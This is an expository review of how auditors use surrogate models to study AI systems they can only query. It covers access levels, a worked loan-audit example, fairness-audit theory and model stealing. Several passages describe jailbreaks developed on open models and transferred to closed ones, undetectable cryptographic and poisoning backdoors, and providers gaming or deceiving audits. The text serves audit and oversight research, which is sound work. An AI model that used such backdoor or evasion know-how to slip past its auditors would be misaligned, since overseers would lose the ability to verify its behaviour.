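# Surrogate models as tools for auditing AI systems with limited access

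## Auditing a model that can only be queried

A surrogate model is a model that an investigator studies in place of a system that is too costly or too closed to study directly. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes how protein engineers and materials scientists fit surrogates to the results of past experiments, then search them for promising designs. Neuroscientists use "digital twins" of neurons in a similar way. Surrogates appeal to AI auditors because an outsider can often query a system while its owner keeps everything else about it private. The auditor can examine the inner workings of a surrogate instead.

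*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit as a systematic evaluation of a system, usually against criteria fixed in advance. It also sorts auditors by their tie to the organisation under review. Internal auditors work for the organisation, external auditors work under contract to it, and third-party auditors, such as regulators or journalists, have no such tie. Some AI audits are required by law, such as New York City's yearly bias audit of automated tools that employers use to make hiring decisions. Others are voluntary, such as the tests for dangerous capabilities that outside groups run on new language models.

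### What an auditor may receive

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the system's internals, such as the probabilities from which a language model samples its next word. White-box access covers the whole system, including its weights (the numbers set by training) and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further). Outside-the-box access provides contextual information such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. The boundaries are not firm. For example, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access.

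A small increase in access helps an auditor a good deal. Suppose a language model answers "yes" to a question. If the interface returns only text, the auditor learns one word. If it also returns log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to possible next words), the auditor may learn that "yes" had a probability of 62%, and that changing one word in the question lowers it to 55% without changing the answer. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surrogate Fidelity* that two log-probabilities are enough to compute the log-odds, log P(yes) − log P(no), so even a short list of likely words gives the auditor a graded measurement. They had to leave the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their comparison because those models return no log-probabilities.

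Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access cannot support a rigorous audit. A system accepts so many inputs that the auditor can try only a small fraction and has to guess which ones matter. Ordinary test sets tend to miss jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) and backdoors (behaviours that a secret trigger switches on). Queries can reveal failures, but without further assumptions no finite number of queries can guarantee that none exist. The auditor's choice of inputs also biases the result, and a developer who knows the tests can change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor also cannot test a safety filter separately from the model behind it. Asking the system to explain its answers helps little, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they arrived at those answers.

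An auditor who has a model's weights can compute a gradient, the direction in which changing an input makes a failure more likely fastest, and follow it. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as indirect versions of this, in which the attacker uses gradients to develop an attack on an open model and then tries it on the closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. Casper and colleagues rightly present this as a point against black-box access, but it is also the simplest form of the surrogate method.

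Cen and Alur are more content with black-box access, which they treat as the minimum that every auditor should have. An advantage they see is that whatever a query reveals is definitely a property of the system, whereas evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. They concede that queries are not always sufficient and reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or practices. So the two papers disagree less than their emphasis suggests. How often an auditor needs more than queries remains an open question between them.

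In practice, the developer usually decides how much access auditors get. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products. Developers worry about leaks, with some reason. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which outsiders used log-probabilities to infer details of a model's architecture. Supervising outside auditors also takes staff time. Casper and colleagues add that deeper access might expose weaknesses and bring reputational harm or legal liability, which gives developers another reason to limit it. Time is also short. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had about one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

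The largest developers began giving some outside evaluators more access in the autumn of 2026. Until then, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, third parties had mostly tested frontier models through external interfaces before deployment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that evaluators often saw only the final version, shortly before release. In October, Anthropic started to give a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, though Mowshowitz judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that these fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged. These arrangements cover only a few chosen organisations, and university groups and newspapers still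 have only the public interface. A hospital that wants to examine a model it has bought may also be limited to queries, because commercial clinical models often come only as an interface that returns predictions (Liu and Yang, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, 2026).

### The closed loop

The *target* is the system under study, which the auditor can query but not open. The *surrogate* is a model that the auditor has full access to and uses in the target's place. The *query budget* is the number of inputs the auditor can send to the target. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026), which audits language models for unfairness, uses a budget of 1,000 calls as an example. The budget is limited by price, by rate limits, and by data-protection law, which discourages auditors from sending more personal data than they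 need.

The procedure for fitting a surrogate comes from research on theft. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, describe an attacker who sends inputs x₁, …, x_N to a target M, records the answers, and then picks, from some family H of candidate models, the one whose answers differ least from the target's:

M′ = argmin over m in H of Σᵢ L(m(xᵢ), M(xᵢ)),

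where L measures the difference between two answers. The thief stops there and uses the copy. An auditor goes on to use the copy to decide what to ask next.

In a hypothetical case, a bank scores loan applications with a model that an auditor may query 1,000 times. Each application lists an income and 30 yes-or-no entries, such as whether the applicant rents, is self-employed or is over 60. The model returns the log-odds of approval, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of approval to the probability of refusal. The auditor doesn't know that the model subtracts 1.0 from the log-odds of anyone who is both over 60 and self-employed, which lowers a 70% chance of approval to 46%.

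Checking every pair of entries directly would take too many queries. Thirty entries make 435 pairs. A fair comparison for one pair needs four applications that are identical except that one has both entries, one has only the first, one has only the second, and one has neither. Making ten such comparisons for each pair would take 17,400 queries.

The auditor therefore begins by *querying* broadly. She sends 400 made-up applications with incomes between 20,000 and 120,000 and sets each yes-or-no entry by coin toss. About 100 of the applicants are both over 60 and self-employed, and about 100 have both entries in any other given pair. Each answer therefore gives her information about all 435 pairs at once, which saves queries. She then *fits* a surrogate, here a small neural network, to the 400 answers.

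Running the surrogate takes very little compute, so she can search it with millions of applications for combinations of traits that change the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. In the two combinations that stand out, self-employed people over 60 appear to lose 0.8 and renters with incomes of about a million appear to lose 2.0.

Neither finding has been confirmed in the bank's model yet. To *verify* them, she runs 25 four-way comparisons on the bank's model for each finding, using 200 queries in all. The results show that the model does penalize self-employed people over 60, with a true penalty of 1.0, but does not penalize rich renters. She adds the 200 new answers to her data, refits the surrogate, and can repeat the cycle with her remaining 400 queries.

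### Fidelity and accuracy

A good surrogate copies the target's mistakes. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes accuracy, which is how often a model gives the right answer, from fidelity, which is how often it gives the target's answer, right or wrong. When the target errs, a surrogate that gives the same wrong answer is faithful but inaccurate.

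Suppose the bank has repayment records for 1,000 people who received loans before it adopted its model. The bank's model makes the right decision on 850 of their old applications. Its 150 errors include 60 self-employed people over the age of 60 who repaid in full but whom it refuses only because of the penalty. For simplicity, suppose the penalty changes no other decision. The auditor has fitted two candidate surrogates, model A to the answers of the bank's model and model B to the repayment records.

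| | Right decisions | Same decision as the target | Wrongful refusals repeated (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 850 | 1,000 | 60 |
| Model A | 840 | 970 | 57 |
| Model B | 910 | 900 | 0 |

Model B would make better lending decisions, but it is useless for this audit because it does not reproduce the flaw the auditor is looking for.

A high fidelity score is not enough either. Suppose a third model matches the target except that it lacks the penalty. It would give the target's decision for 940 of the 1,000 people, a fidelity of 94%, but an auditor could not find the flaw by examining it. Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity relative to a particular distribution of inputs. Only a functionally equivalent copy, which agrees with the target on every possible input, has perfect fidelity on every distribution. An auditor who quotes a fidelity figure should say which inputs she used to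 measure it, and preferably also report fidelity within the groups that the audit is about.

### Fitted surrogates and stand-in models

The loan surrogate and the thief's copy are both *fitted surrogates*, which are models trained on the target's answers. An auditor can also use an existing open model unchanged, as a *stand-in model*. The attacks that carried over from open models to GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on stand-in models.

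A stand-in needs no queries until verification, and the auditor can inspect its weights and activations. This is a serious advantage when the target is a large language model, because a few hundred answers are not enough to train a copy from scratch. But any resemblance between the stand-in and the target comes from luck or similar training data, and nothing in the procedure improves it. With fitting, each answer makes the surrogate more like the target. An auditor can also combine the two methods. Zhao and colleagues mention attackers who fine-tune a smaller pre-trained model on the target's output, which turns a stand-in into a fitted surrogate.

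### Three uses of a surrogate

An auditor can use a surrogate to choose queries, to estimate a quantity, or to provide evidence about the target. Each use requires more of the surrogate than the one before.

A surrogate used to choose queries only has to rank promising inputs above unpromising ones, which Hartmann and colleagues call a "strictly weaker requirement" than copying the target's scores. In their audits, a surrogate needed roughly 500 to 750 queries to mimic the target reliably, but its ranking of candidates was useful even when its scores only partly matched the target's. The loan auditor's surrogate got the size of the penalty wrong and produced a false lead, and these errors wasted 100 queries. Missed flaws are a greater danger, because verification queries can catch false alarms but not flaws that the surrogate failed to pick up. If the surrogate had smoothed the penalty away,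 the search would never have pointed to it, and the auditor would have had nothing to verify.

An error that shrinks every score in proportion leaves a ranking unchanged, but it distorts an estimate. If the auditor reads the size of the penalty off the surrogate and reports 0.8, she is wrong by a fifth. Running more applications through the surrogate will not reduce this error, because it only makes her more certain of what the surrogate does. To correct it, she has to measure the gap between surrogate and target by querying the target.

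An auditor needs the most from a surrogate when using it as evidence that the target discriminates, that it does not, or that it does so for a certain reason. The surrogate then has to match the target on inputs that nobody has sent to the target. If the claim concerns reasons, matching answers are not enough. A loan model might penalise age itself or the number of years since an applicant's first bank account, and the two rules would give the same result for most applicants. Chlenski and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared open language models with closed ones. They removed one sentence at a time from a prompt and recorded how far each model's log-odds moved. Even when models gave the same answer, it often depended on different sentences.

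Evidence of this sort also lacks the advantage that Cen and Alur saw in black-box access. The developer can reply that the flaw is in the auditor's copy, and the auditor cannot rebut this without a verification query. This remains true even when the copy has high average fidelity. Liu and Yang built surrogates that reproduced nearly all the variation in their targets' log-odds, and still concluded that problems reported by the auditor must be checked on the model itself.

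### Why a search leaves the data behind

The false lead about rich renters reflects a general problem with *out-of-distribution inputs*, which are unlike anything in the data used to fit the surrogate. The auditor's data stopped at an income of 120,000, and the false lead involved incomes of a million. Within the range of the data, the network had learned a slight tilt, so that the gap between owners and renters widened by 0.2 from the lowest income to the highest. The tilt was a quirk of the 400 applications and too small to matter there, but the network extended it to higher incomes. At 1,020,000, which is ten times as far from the lowest income as 120,000 is, the same tilt widens the gap by 2.0, twice the size of the real penalty.

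A search tends to end up in such places. Write the surrogate's output as f̂(x) = f(x) + e(x), where f is the target and e the surrogate's error. An input can score highly on f̂ because f is large or because e is large, and the search cannot tell which. Near the data, fitting keeps e small. Far away nothing does, so a search that ranges widely enough will sooner or later find an input where the error is enormous. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe this for the common method of gradient ascent, which improves an input by small steps,

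xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η∇f̂(xₜ),

with η as the step size. The target f appears nowhere in the rule. Any overestimate in f̂ pulls the search towards inputs that, in their word, "fool" the model. Kim and colleagues call the result objective hacking.

A surrogate can be accurate on average and still miss what an auditor is looking for. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, review proofs that some families of functions are easy to learn on average and easy to optimise with free access, but impossible to optimise from a reasonable number of fixed samples. In one such family, with values between 0 and 1, no algorithm can guarantee a result much closer than 1/2 to the true minimum. The location of the minimum depends on a hidden division of the variables. The samples are enough to predict the function's value almost everywhere else, but they almost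 never reveal the critical part of that division. An auditor can miss a penalty on a small group in much the same way. Qian and colleagues also prove that, for several standard search methods, the surrogate only needs to be accurate along the path the search takes.

Trabucco and colleagues address this problem by training the surrogate to predict low values for the inputs that gradient ascent reaches, which keeps the search close to the data. This suits a designer who wants one safe, good protein better than it suits an auditor, since a real flaw may lie among unusual inputs and a cautious surrogate would steer the search away from it. Designers need this caution because they often cannot run another experiment, whereas an auditor with queries left can check the surrogate's predictions against the model. The 100 queries that ruled out the suspected flaw among high-income renters also gave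 the surrogate its first data on high incomes, so the same mistake will not draw the next search there.

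## Theory: what can be learned from queries alone

### Random sampling

An auditor can learn a good deal without any surrogate. She draws inputs at random from the population that the target serves, sends them, and counts the answers. Suppose she wants to know what share of applications the bank's model refuses. If the true share is p and she sends m applications, the share she observes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m), and about 95% of the time it falls within 1.96 standard errors of p. For a margin of 0.02 she needs

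m = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / 0.02².

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, which gives 2,401 queries. If the model refused only 5% of applicants, 457 queries would be enough, but she cannot assume that in advance.

The number of possible inputs does not appear in the formula, so a model that accepts any text needs no more queries than one that accepts 31 entries on a form. Halving the margin to 0.01 quadruples the queries to 9,604. Comparing two groups at a margin of 0.02 also takes 9,604 queries, or 4,802 per group, because both shares are estimates with their own error. An auditor with 1,000 queries to split between two groups can measure the gap between them only to within about 0.06. A surrogate is worth building only if it improves on these figures.

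### Rare behaviour

Random sampling works poorly for rare events. Suppose a language model gives dangerous instructions in reply to 1 prompt in 100,000. If an auditor sends it 10,000 random prompts, the chance that every reply is harmless is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. A surrogate fitted to those harmless replies would have no example of the dangerous behaviour to learn from, so it could match the target on every prompt the auditor sent and never give dangerous instructions. Yet if the target answered ten million prompts a day, it would give dangerous instructions about 100 times a day.

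*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that if a behaviour occurs at rate ε, an auditor needs about ln(1/η)/ε random queries to limit the chance of never seeing it to η. For a rate of 1 in 100,000 and a 5% chance of missing it, that is about 300,000 queries. An auditor who stops after 10,000 harmless replies can rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the true rate.

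A behaviour can also be rare in testing and common in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on few snowy scenes and then driven only in a snowy region. Suppose a trigger occurs in 1 in 100,000 test inputs but 1 in 5 inputs after release, and the model fails on every input with the trigger and on no others. Srivastava's lower bound then implies that any method of estimating the failure rate from 10,000 test inputs will, for some model, be off by at least 4.5 percentage points on average.

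Choosing the inputs carefully does not always help. Srivastava considers a target whose harmful inputs are scattered at random, so the answer to one query reveals nothing about the next. However the auditor picks her m queries, the chance that one of them hits a harmful input is at most mε, which is again 10% in the example. No surrogate could improve on this, because the answers contain no pattern for it to learn. The surrogate in the loan audit succeeded because a quarter of the random applications carried the hidden penalty. A surrogate saves queries only if the target's answers to some inputs help predict its answers to others, and the auditor cannot know that they do without assuming something about the target.

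### The version space

The usual way to state such an assumption is to name a class H of candidate models and suppose that the target, h\*, is one of them. After the auditor has queried a set of inputs S, the *version space* is the set of candidates that agree with every answer so far:

H(h\*, S) = {h in H : h(x) = h\*(x) for all x in S}.

Even if a surrogate reproduces every answer the auditor has received, other models fit those answers just as well and may behave quite differently on inputs she has not tried.

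Let μ(h) be the quantity she wants to know, such as the share of applicants that model h approves. If she knows the population of applicants, she can compute μ for any candidate without a query. The target always agrees with its own answers, so if it belongs to H at all, it belongs to the version space, and

min μ(h) ≤ μ(h\*) ≤ max μ(h),

where h ranges over the version space. The distance between the two ends is the *μ-diameter*. An auditor who reports the midpoint is wrong by at most half of it, and this holds with certainty, whereas a sampling margin fails one time in twenty.

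For example, suppose the auditor believes that a bank approves everyone above a certain income. She knows the distribution of incomes, so she can describe each candidate rule by the percentage of applicants it approves. Using whole percentages from 0% to 100% gives 101 candidates. She ranks 100 typical applicants by income and submits the one ranked 51st from the top. The bank refuses, so its approval rate is at most 50%. It approves the applicant ranked 26th, so the rate is at least 26%. It then approves the 38th and refuses the 44th and the 41st, which leaves only the candidates that approve 38%, 39% or 40%. After these five queries, she reports 39%, which is off by at most one point, a tighter estimate than 2,401 random queries would give.

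The auditor needs so few queries only because she assumes that the bank's rule belongs to H. Suppose the bank approves applicants in the top 40% by income unless they are self-employed, and one applicant in five is self-employed at every level of income. Its true approval rate is then 32%. If the five applicants she sent all happened to be employees, the bank's answers are the same as before, and she cannot tell from them that her interval of 38% to 40% excludes the true rate. The refusal of a self-employed applicant near the top of the income scale would have emptied the version space and shown her that the class was wrong, but she has no reason to send such an applicant when bisecting the scale. Random sampling requires no assumption about H, and 2,401 random applications would have given her an estimate close to 32%.

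She could protect herself by using a larger class. If H also contained rules that refuse all self-employed applicants, the same five answers would leave an interval from 30.4% to 40%, which includes the true value but is five times as wide. This choice is harder for the auditor of a large neural network, because a class broad enough to contain the network may leave an interval too wide to use.

### Active fairness auditing

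Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, built an audit procedure on the version space. Their target is a yes-or-no classifier, such as a lender's model. The quantity of interest is the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' approval rates:

μ(h) = Pr(h(x) = yes | group 1) − Pr(h(x) = yes | group 0).

The auditor knows H and the population of applicants, and she wants an estimate within ε of the target's gap.

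Yan and Zhang also want the estimate to stay accurate if the company changes its model. A company could pass its audit and then swap in a more profitable model, and an auditor who repeated her old queries would notice only if the new model answered them differently. They call an estimate *manipulation-proof* if it lies within ε of the gap of every model in the version space, so it stays accurate whichever of these models the company switches to. Random sampling does not give this protection. Suppose a group has 5,000 members, H contains every possible pattern of decisions about them, and the auditor queries 2,500 at random. Her estimate will be good for the current model, but the company can then change its decisions on the other 2,500 and move the group's approval rate by up to 50 percentage points without contradicting any answer it gave her.

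Their optimal procedure treats the audit as a game against an opponent who chooses the answers. The cost of a version space V is zero if its μ-diameter is at most 2ε. Otherwise it is

Cost(V) = 1 + minₓ max_y Cost(V[x, y]),

where V[x, y] contains the members of V that give answer y to input x. At each turn the auditor sends the input whose worse answer leaves the cheapest audit still to do. With the income thresholds and a margin of two points, this amounts to bisection, and the cost is five queries. Yan and Zhang prove that the procedure never needs more than Cost(H) queries and that no deterministic procedure can guarantee the result with fewer. Unfortunately, they also show that even a rough approximation of Cost is intractable to compute for large classes, under a standard assumption of complexity theory.

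They therefore offer a second procedure, which works with a surrogate:

1. A learning algorithm fits a surrogate ĥ to the answers so far.
2. The auditor assembles a test set T without sending it. Among all candidates that agree with ĥ on T, she finds the one with the largest gap and the one with the smallest. While the two gaps differ by more than 2ε, she adds inputs on which either candidate disagrees with ĥ.
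3. She sends T to the target.
4. If the target's answers all match those of ĥ, she reports the midpoint of the two gaps and stops. If not, she passes the answers to the learning algorithm and starts again.

This is the closed loop of the loan audit with a stopping rule. The verification queries go to the inputs where an error in the surrogate would matter for the gap, and the surrogate may stay wrong elsewhere. The loop ends because a suitable learning algorithm makes only a limited number M of mistakes. One that follows the majority of the remaining candidates makes at most log₂|H|, or about 20 for a million candidates. With probability 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε and the number of queries is at most of the order of

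Cost(H) · M · log(|H|M/δ) · log|X|,

where |X| is the number of possible inputs.

Yan and Zhang tried the second procedure on logistic regression models for two small datasets, on criminal recidivism (COMPAS) and student performance, with budgets of 20 to 120 queries. It left a narrower interval than random sampling or a standard active-learning method at every budget. The results for ordinary accuracy were less clear. One of the two active methods usually had a smaller average error than random sampling, but which one did varied with the budget.

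These are linear models, for which step 2 is a manageable computation. Hartmann and colleagues judge that the method does not scale to language models, so they instead keep any small language model whose scores come within a tolerance of the target's. But a much larger commercial target may well lie outside the class of small models, in which case the resulting interval is an informed guess with no guarantee.

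Estimating a gap can take far less information than copying the model. For linear classifiers on d input features, with normally distributed features in each group, Yan and Zhang show that the necessary number of queries grows as the smaller of d and 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.02, 1/ε² is 2,500, so an auditor could save many queries on a model with 30 features. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a method that learns only how the target treats members of different groups relative to one another. Its query bounds depend on how freely the model class can alter single comparisons between groups, which settles a question that Yan and Zhang had left open. In their experiments, Ajarra and Basu obtained accurate estimates while several different models still fitted all the answers. An auditor who wants only to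 estimate the gap therefore does not need a surrogate that matches the target everywhere.

### Models that can fit anything

The advantage of choosing queries shrinks as the class grows. A common measure of a class's size is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which its members can assign every possible pattern of answers. Yan and Zhang prove that once this number exceeds about 1/ε², which is 2,500 when ε is 0.02, no procedure can do much better than random sampling for some targets and populations. This is a worst-case result, and an actual lender's model may be far easier. But a large neural network can have a VC dimension well above 2,500, so an auditor who hopes to save queries on one is relying on it being easier than the worst case.

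Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, obtained a starker result for manipulation-proof estimates. Let H contain every function from inputs to yes or no. Then, whatever the target and whatever the auditor asks, the μ-diameter after querying S is exactly

2 − (share of group 1 in S + share of group 0 in S).

The proof relies on the fact that, in a class this large, an answer about one applicant implies nothing about any other. One model that fits all the answers approves every unqueried applicant in group 1 and refuses every unqueried applicant in group 0, and another does the reverse. Only the number of people the auditor queries in each group matters, so she may as well pick them at random. With two groups of 500,000 and 500 queries in each, the diameter is 1.998 out of a possible 2, so the audit barely constrains the company's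 next model. An auditor who does not know the company's class is in the same position, since she has to allow for every function.

Few real models can fit everything, so Godinot and colleagues also studied a toy model that memorises the answers to m inputs and outputs "no" for the rest. With 1,000 possible inputs and m = 500, even the best choice of 300 queries leaves a diameter of about 1. They extend the argument to models that can fit any moderately sized set of answers, even random ones, and remain accurate on other inputs. Large neural networks often have this property, so a company could train one to pass the auditor's tests and still treat everyone else however it liked.

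Their experiments on three tabular datasets are somewhat more encouraging. They compared 500 configurations of linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees, and found that the diameter after a random audit rose with a configuration's capacity to fit arbitrary labels. But on the two larger datasets, the configurations that predicted best had modest capacity and a diameter near zero, so an honest company would probably pick a model that is easy to audit. A dishonest company could pick one that is hard to audit and, in most cases, lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

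The theorem limits protection against a later switch, but an auditor can still measure the model that is running now. Yan and Zhang give the example of a group of a million people, a class that allows any pattern of decisions about them, and a margin of 0.25. Thirty random queries are enough to estimate the present gap with 95% confidence, whereas a manipulation-proof estimate takes more than 500,000. An auditor who can come back unannounced and sample again may not need the stronger guarantee.

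Godinot and colleagues assume that the company answers truthfully during the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) examines how the usual black-box fairness audit fails when the provider manipulates it. Ajarra and Basu have a version of their method for owners who falsify answers, but it requires the chance of a false answer to stay below one half.

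### Backdoors that queries cannot reach

A developer can also hide a behaviour so well that no feasible number of queries would reveal it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train its loan model. The firm wants to sell applicants guaranteed approval, and uses a digital signature scheme to do it. In such a scheme, a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them. Without the secret key, nobody can in practice produce a valid signature for a new message.

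The firm adds a signature check to an honest model. The check treats the least significant digits of an application as a signature on the rest. It approves any application with a valid signature and leaves all others, which is practically every application anyone sends, to the honest model. The firm can therefore get any application approved by altering a few digits that no one looks at.

To catch this with queries, an auditor would have to send an application on which the altered and honest models differ, which means forging a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient procedure can forge one if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Every answer the auditor receives matches the honest model's, so her surrogate will be a copy of the honest model. Even if it had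 perfect fidelity on every input she could test, searching it would never reveal the backdoor. If she obtained a few leaked signed applications, she still could not use them to make another.

An auditor with the weights might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise. For two simple kinds of network, however, they also planted backdoors by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient method can detect these backdoors, even with the weights and the training data, so full access would not have solved the bank's problem in this case.

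An attacker needs a good deal of control to do any of this. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that nobody can install such a backdoor merely by slipping mislabelled examples into the training data. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, a defender can learn it the same way. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, a trigger that depended on one secret position was about as easy to reconstruct as to install. A trigger based on a hard cryptographic problem could be neither installed nor reconstructed. This helps a defender who has the weights and a collection of known triggers, but an auditor with queries alone still has to find the first trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) finds a similar limit for randomly chosen triggers. Efficient defence can be easier than learning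 the model, but it becomes impossible for classes of models rich enough that their workings can be hidden.

### When queries are enough to copy a model

Queries are enough for some language models. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, treat a language model as a probability distribution over texts of length T in an alphabet of O symbols. The investigator makes *conditional queries* by supplying the beginning of a text and receiving a random continuation. This is close to what an ordinary chat interface allows.

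Their key assumption concerns the rank of a table with a column for every possible beginning h, a row for every possible continuation f, and the probability Pr(f | h) in each cell. The table is enormous, but it has rank S if every column is a weighted combination of the same S columns. S numbers are then enough to determine the probability of every continuation of a given beginning. The standard example is a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random among S hidden states and emits a symbol from each. However long the text so far, the probability of what follows depends only on how likely the machine is to be in each state.

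The algorithm uses this to find, for each position in the text, a small set of beginnings whose continuations can stand in for all the others. It then learns how the weights change when the text grows by one symbol. Small errors in these steps would multiply along the text, so while generating, the algorithm repeatedly replaces its current estimate with the closest one that satisfies the known constraints. Liu and Moitra prove that for any η between 0 and 1, a number of queries polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η is enough to produce, with probability 1 − η, a copy within η of the target in total variation distance, so the two models' probabilities for any event differ by at most η. The investigator can then sample from the copy as often as she likes without another query. Choosing the beginnings is essential, since researchers believe that learning hidden Markov models from random texts alone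 is computationally hard.

This is the strongest guarantee an auditor could ask of a fitted surrogate, but the surrogate can still miss the behaviours she fears most. With η = 0.01, the copy may entirely lack a behaviour that occurs in 1% of the target's texts. To be sure of catching one that occurs in 1 text in 100,000, she needs η below 0.00001, which makes the factor 1/η in the polynomial more than 100,000. The distance also refers to texts that the target would write from scratch. If the target would almost never write a certain opening, the copy can continue it quite wrongly while barely increasing the total variation distance. Jailbreak prompts are such openings. The theorem also does not contradict the result on backdoors, because validly signed inputs are so rare that a copy without the backdoor would count as nearly perfect.

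The assumption of low rank is also doubtful for real systems. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) regard hidden Markov models as too simple to produce meaningful language. They work with a table of log-probabilities, which is much closer to low rank in modern models. They prove that an investigator who can obtain the log-probabilities of every possible next word can learn such a model efficiently. A simplified version of their algorithm learned enough from a small story-writing model to produce readable sentences.

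The proof requires the error of the best rank-d approximation to fall as 1/d^C for some large constant C, but the researchers found that on OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, it falls roughly as 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes 1,024 times the rank. Many commercial interfaces also return no log-probabilities. Outsiders have extracted parts of production models through queries, including the last layer of one, but no theorem yet guarantees that an auditor's copy of a large commercial model is a good one.

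### What a ranking adds

An auditor who uses a surrogate only to rank inputs needs none of these guarantees. She will find more failures than random sampling would if the surrogate's *precision*, the share of its top picks on which the target fails, exceeds the *base rate*, the share of all inputs in her pool on which the target fails. If the target fails on 1 input in 1,000 and the surrogate's precision is 10%, she finds 100 failures in a thousand picks, while a thousand random queries find one on average. With a precision of only 1%, she still finds ten.

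Fitting the surrogate uses part of the query budget. If an auditor uses 500 queries on random inputs to fit the surrogate and 500 on inputs the surrogate picks, she can expect to find about 50 failures in all. The random queries also find failures, at the base rate, so on average she finds more than she would with 1,000 random queries whenever the surrogate's precision exceeds the base rate.

Reaching that precision is the hard part. If failures occur on 1 in 1,000 inputs, there is a 61% chance that 500 random inputs include none, and a surrogate fitted to yes-or-no answers would then have no failures to learn from. The auditor would need some examples of failure from another source, such as user complaints or an earlier audit, unless the target returns log-odds, which can show a shift towards failure before the answer changes.

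The target failed on 10% of her picks but fails on only 0.1% of the pool, so she cannot report 10% as its failure rate. Her list of hits also does not show that she has found most of the failures. Suppose the pool holds a million inputs and 1,000 of them cause failures, 900 of a kind the surrogate has learned and 100 of a kind it has not. All 100 hits from her 1,000 picks may be of the first kind. She has then found a tenth of the failures and has no sign that the second kind exists. Sending more of the inputs the surrogate ranks highest would mostly turn up more failures of the first kind.

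To learn what she has missed, she has to sample at random from the inputs that the surrogate ranked low. Those 999,000 inputs still contain 900 failures, but a random sample of 1,000 would include none of them about 41% of the time. If she found no failures in the sample, she could rule out only failure rates above 0.3% at 95% confidence, so about 3,000 failures could remain undiscovered. The chance that the sample would include at least one failure of the unknown kind is about 10%.

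## Experiments on neurons: stimuli designed on a digital twin

A neuroscientist who studies vision faces much the same problem as an auditor. She can show an animal a picture and record how strongly a neuron fires, but she cannot see the computation that links the two. She can also test only a tiny fraction of the possible pictures, because an animal will watch a screen for only a few hours and even a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels can form 2^10,000 pictures. Researchers have traditionally picked pictures by hand, guided by a theory of what the neuron might detect, and so risked missing whatever the theory left out.

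A digital twin is a surrogate fitted to a neuron's recorded responses. Researchers can search through far more pictures on it than they could show an animal. As with the loan model, they then have to test their findings on the neuron itself.

### The inception loop

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker, Sinz and their colleagues ran a closed-loop experiment on neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of five mice. V1 is the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes.

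On the first day, each mouse watched 5,000 greyscale photographs for half a second each. It also saw 100 other photographs ten times each, so that the researchers could measure how consistently each neuron responded to the same picture. With pauses, these 6,000 presentations take about an hour and a half. A microscope recorded more than 2,000 neurons at once by picking up light from a protein that glows when a neuron is active.

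Overnight, the researchers fitted a convolutional network, a type of neural network that detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image. All the neurons shared its three main layers, so every photograph helped to train those layers. A separate set of weights for each neuron turned the layers' output into a predicted response. The surrogate also took into account where the mouse was looking, how wide its pupils were and whether it was running. On new photographs, it achieved about 78% of the highest score possible given the neurons' own variability.

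The researchers then searched the network for each chosen neuron's *most exciting input*, the image with the highest predicted response. They started from random noise and used gradient ascent with some additions:

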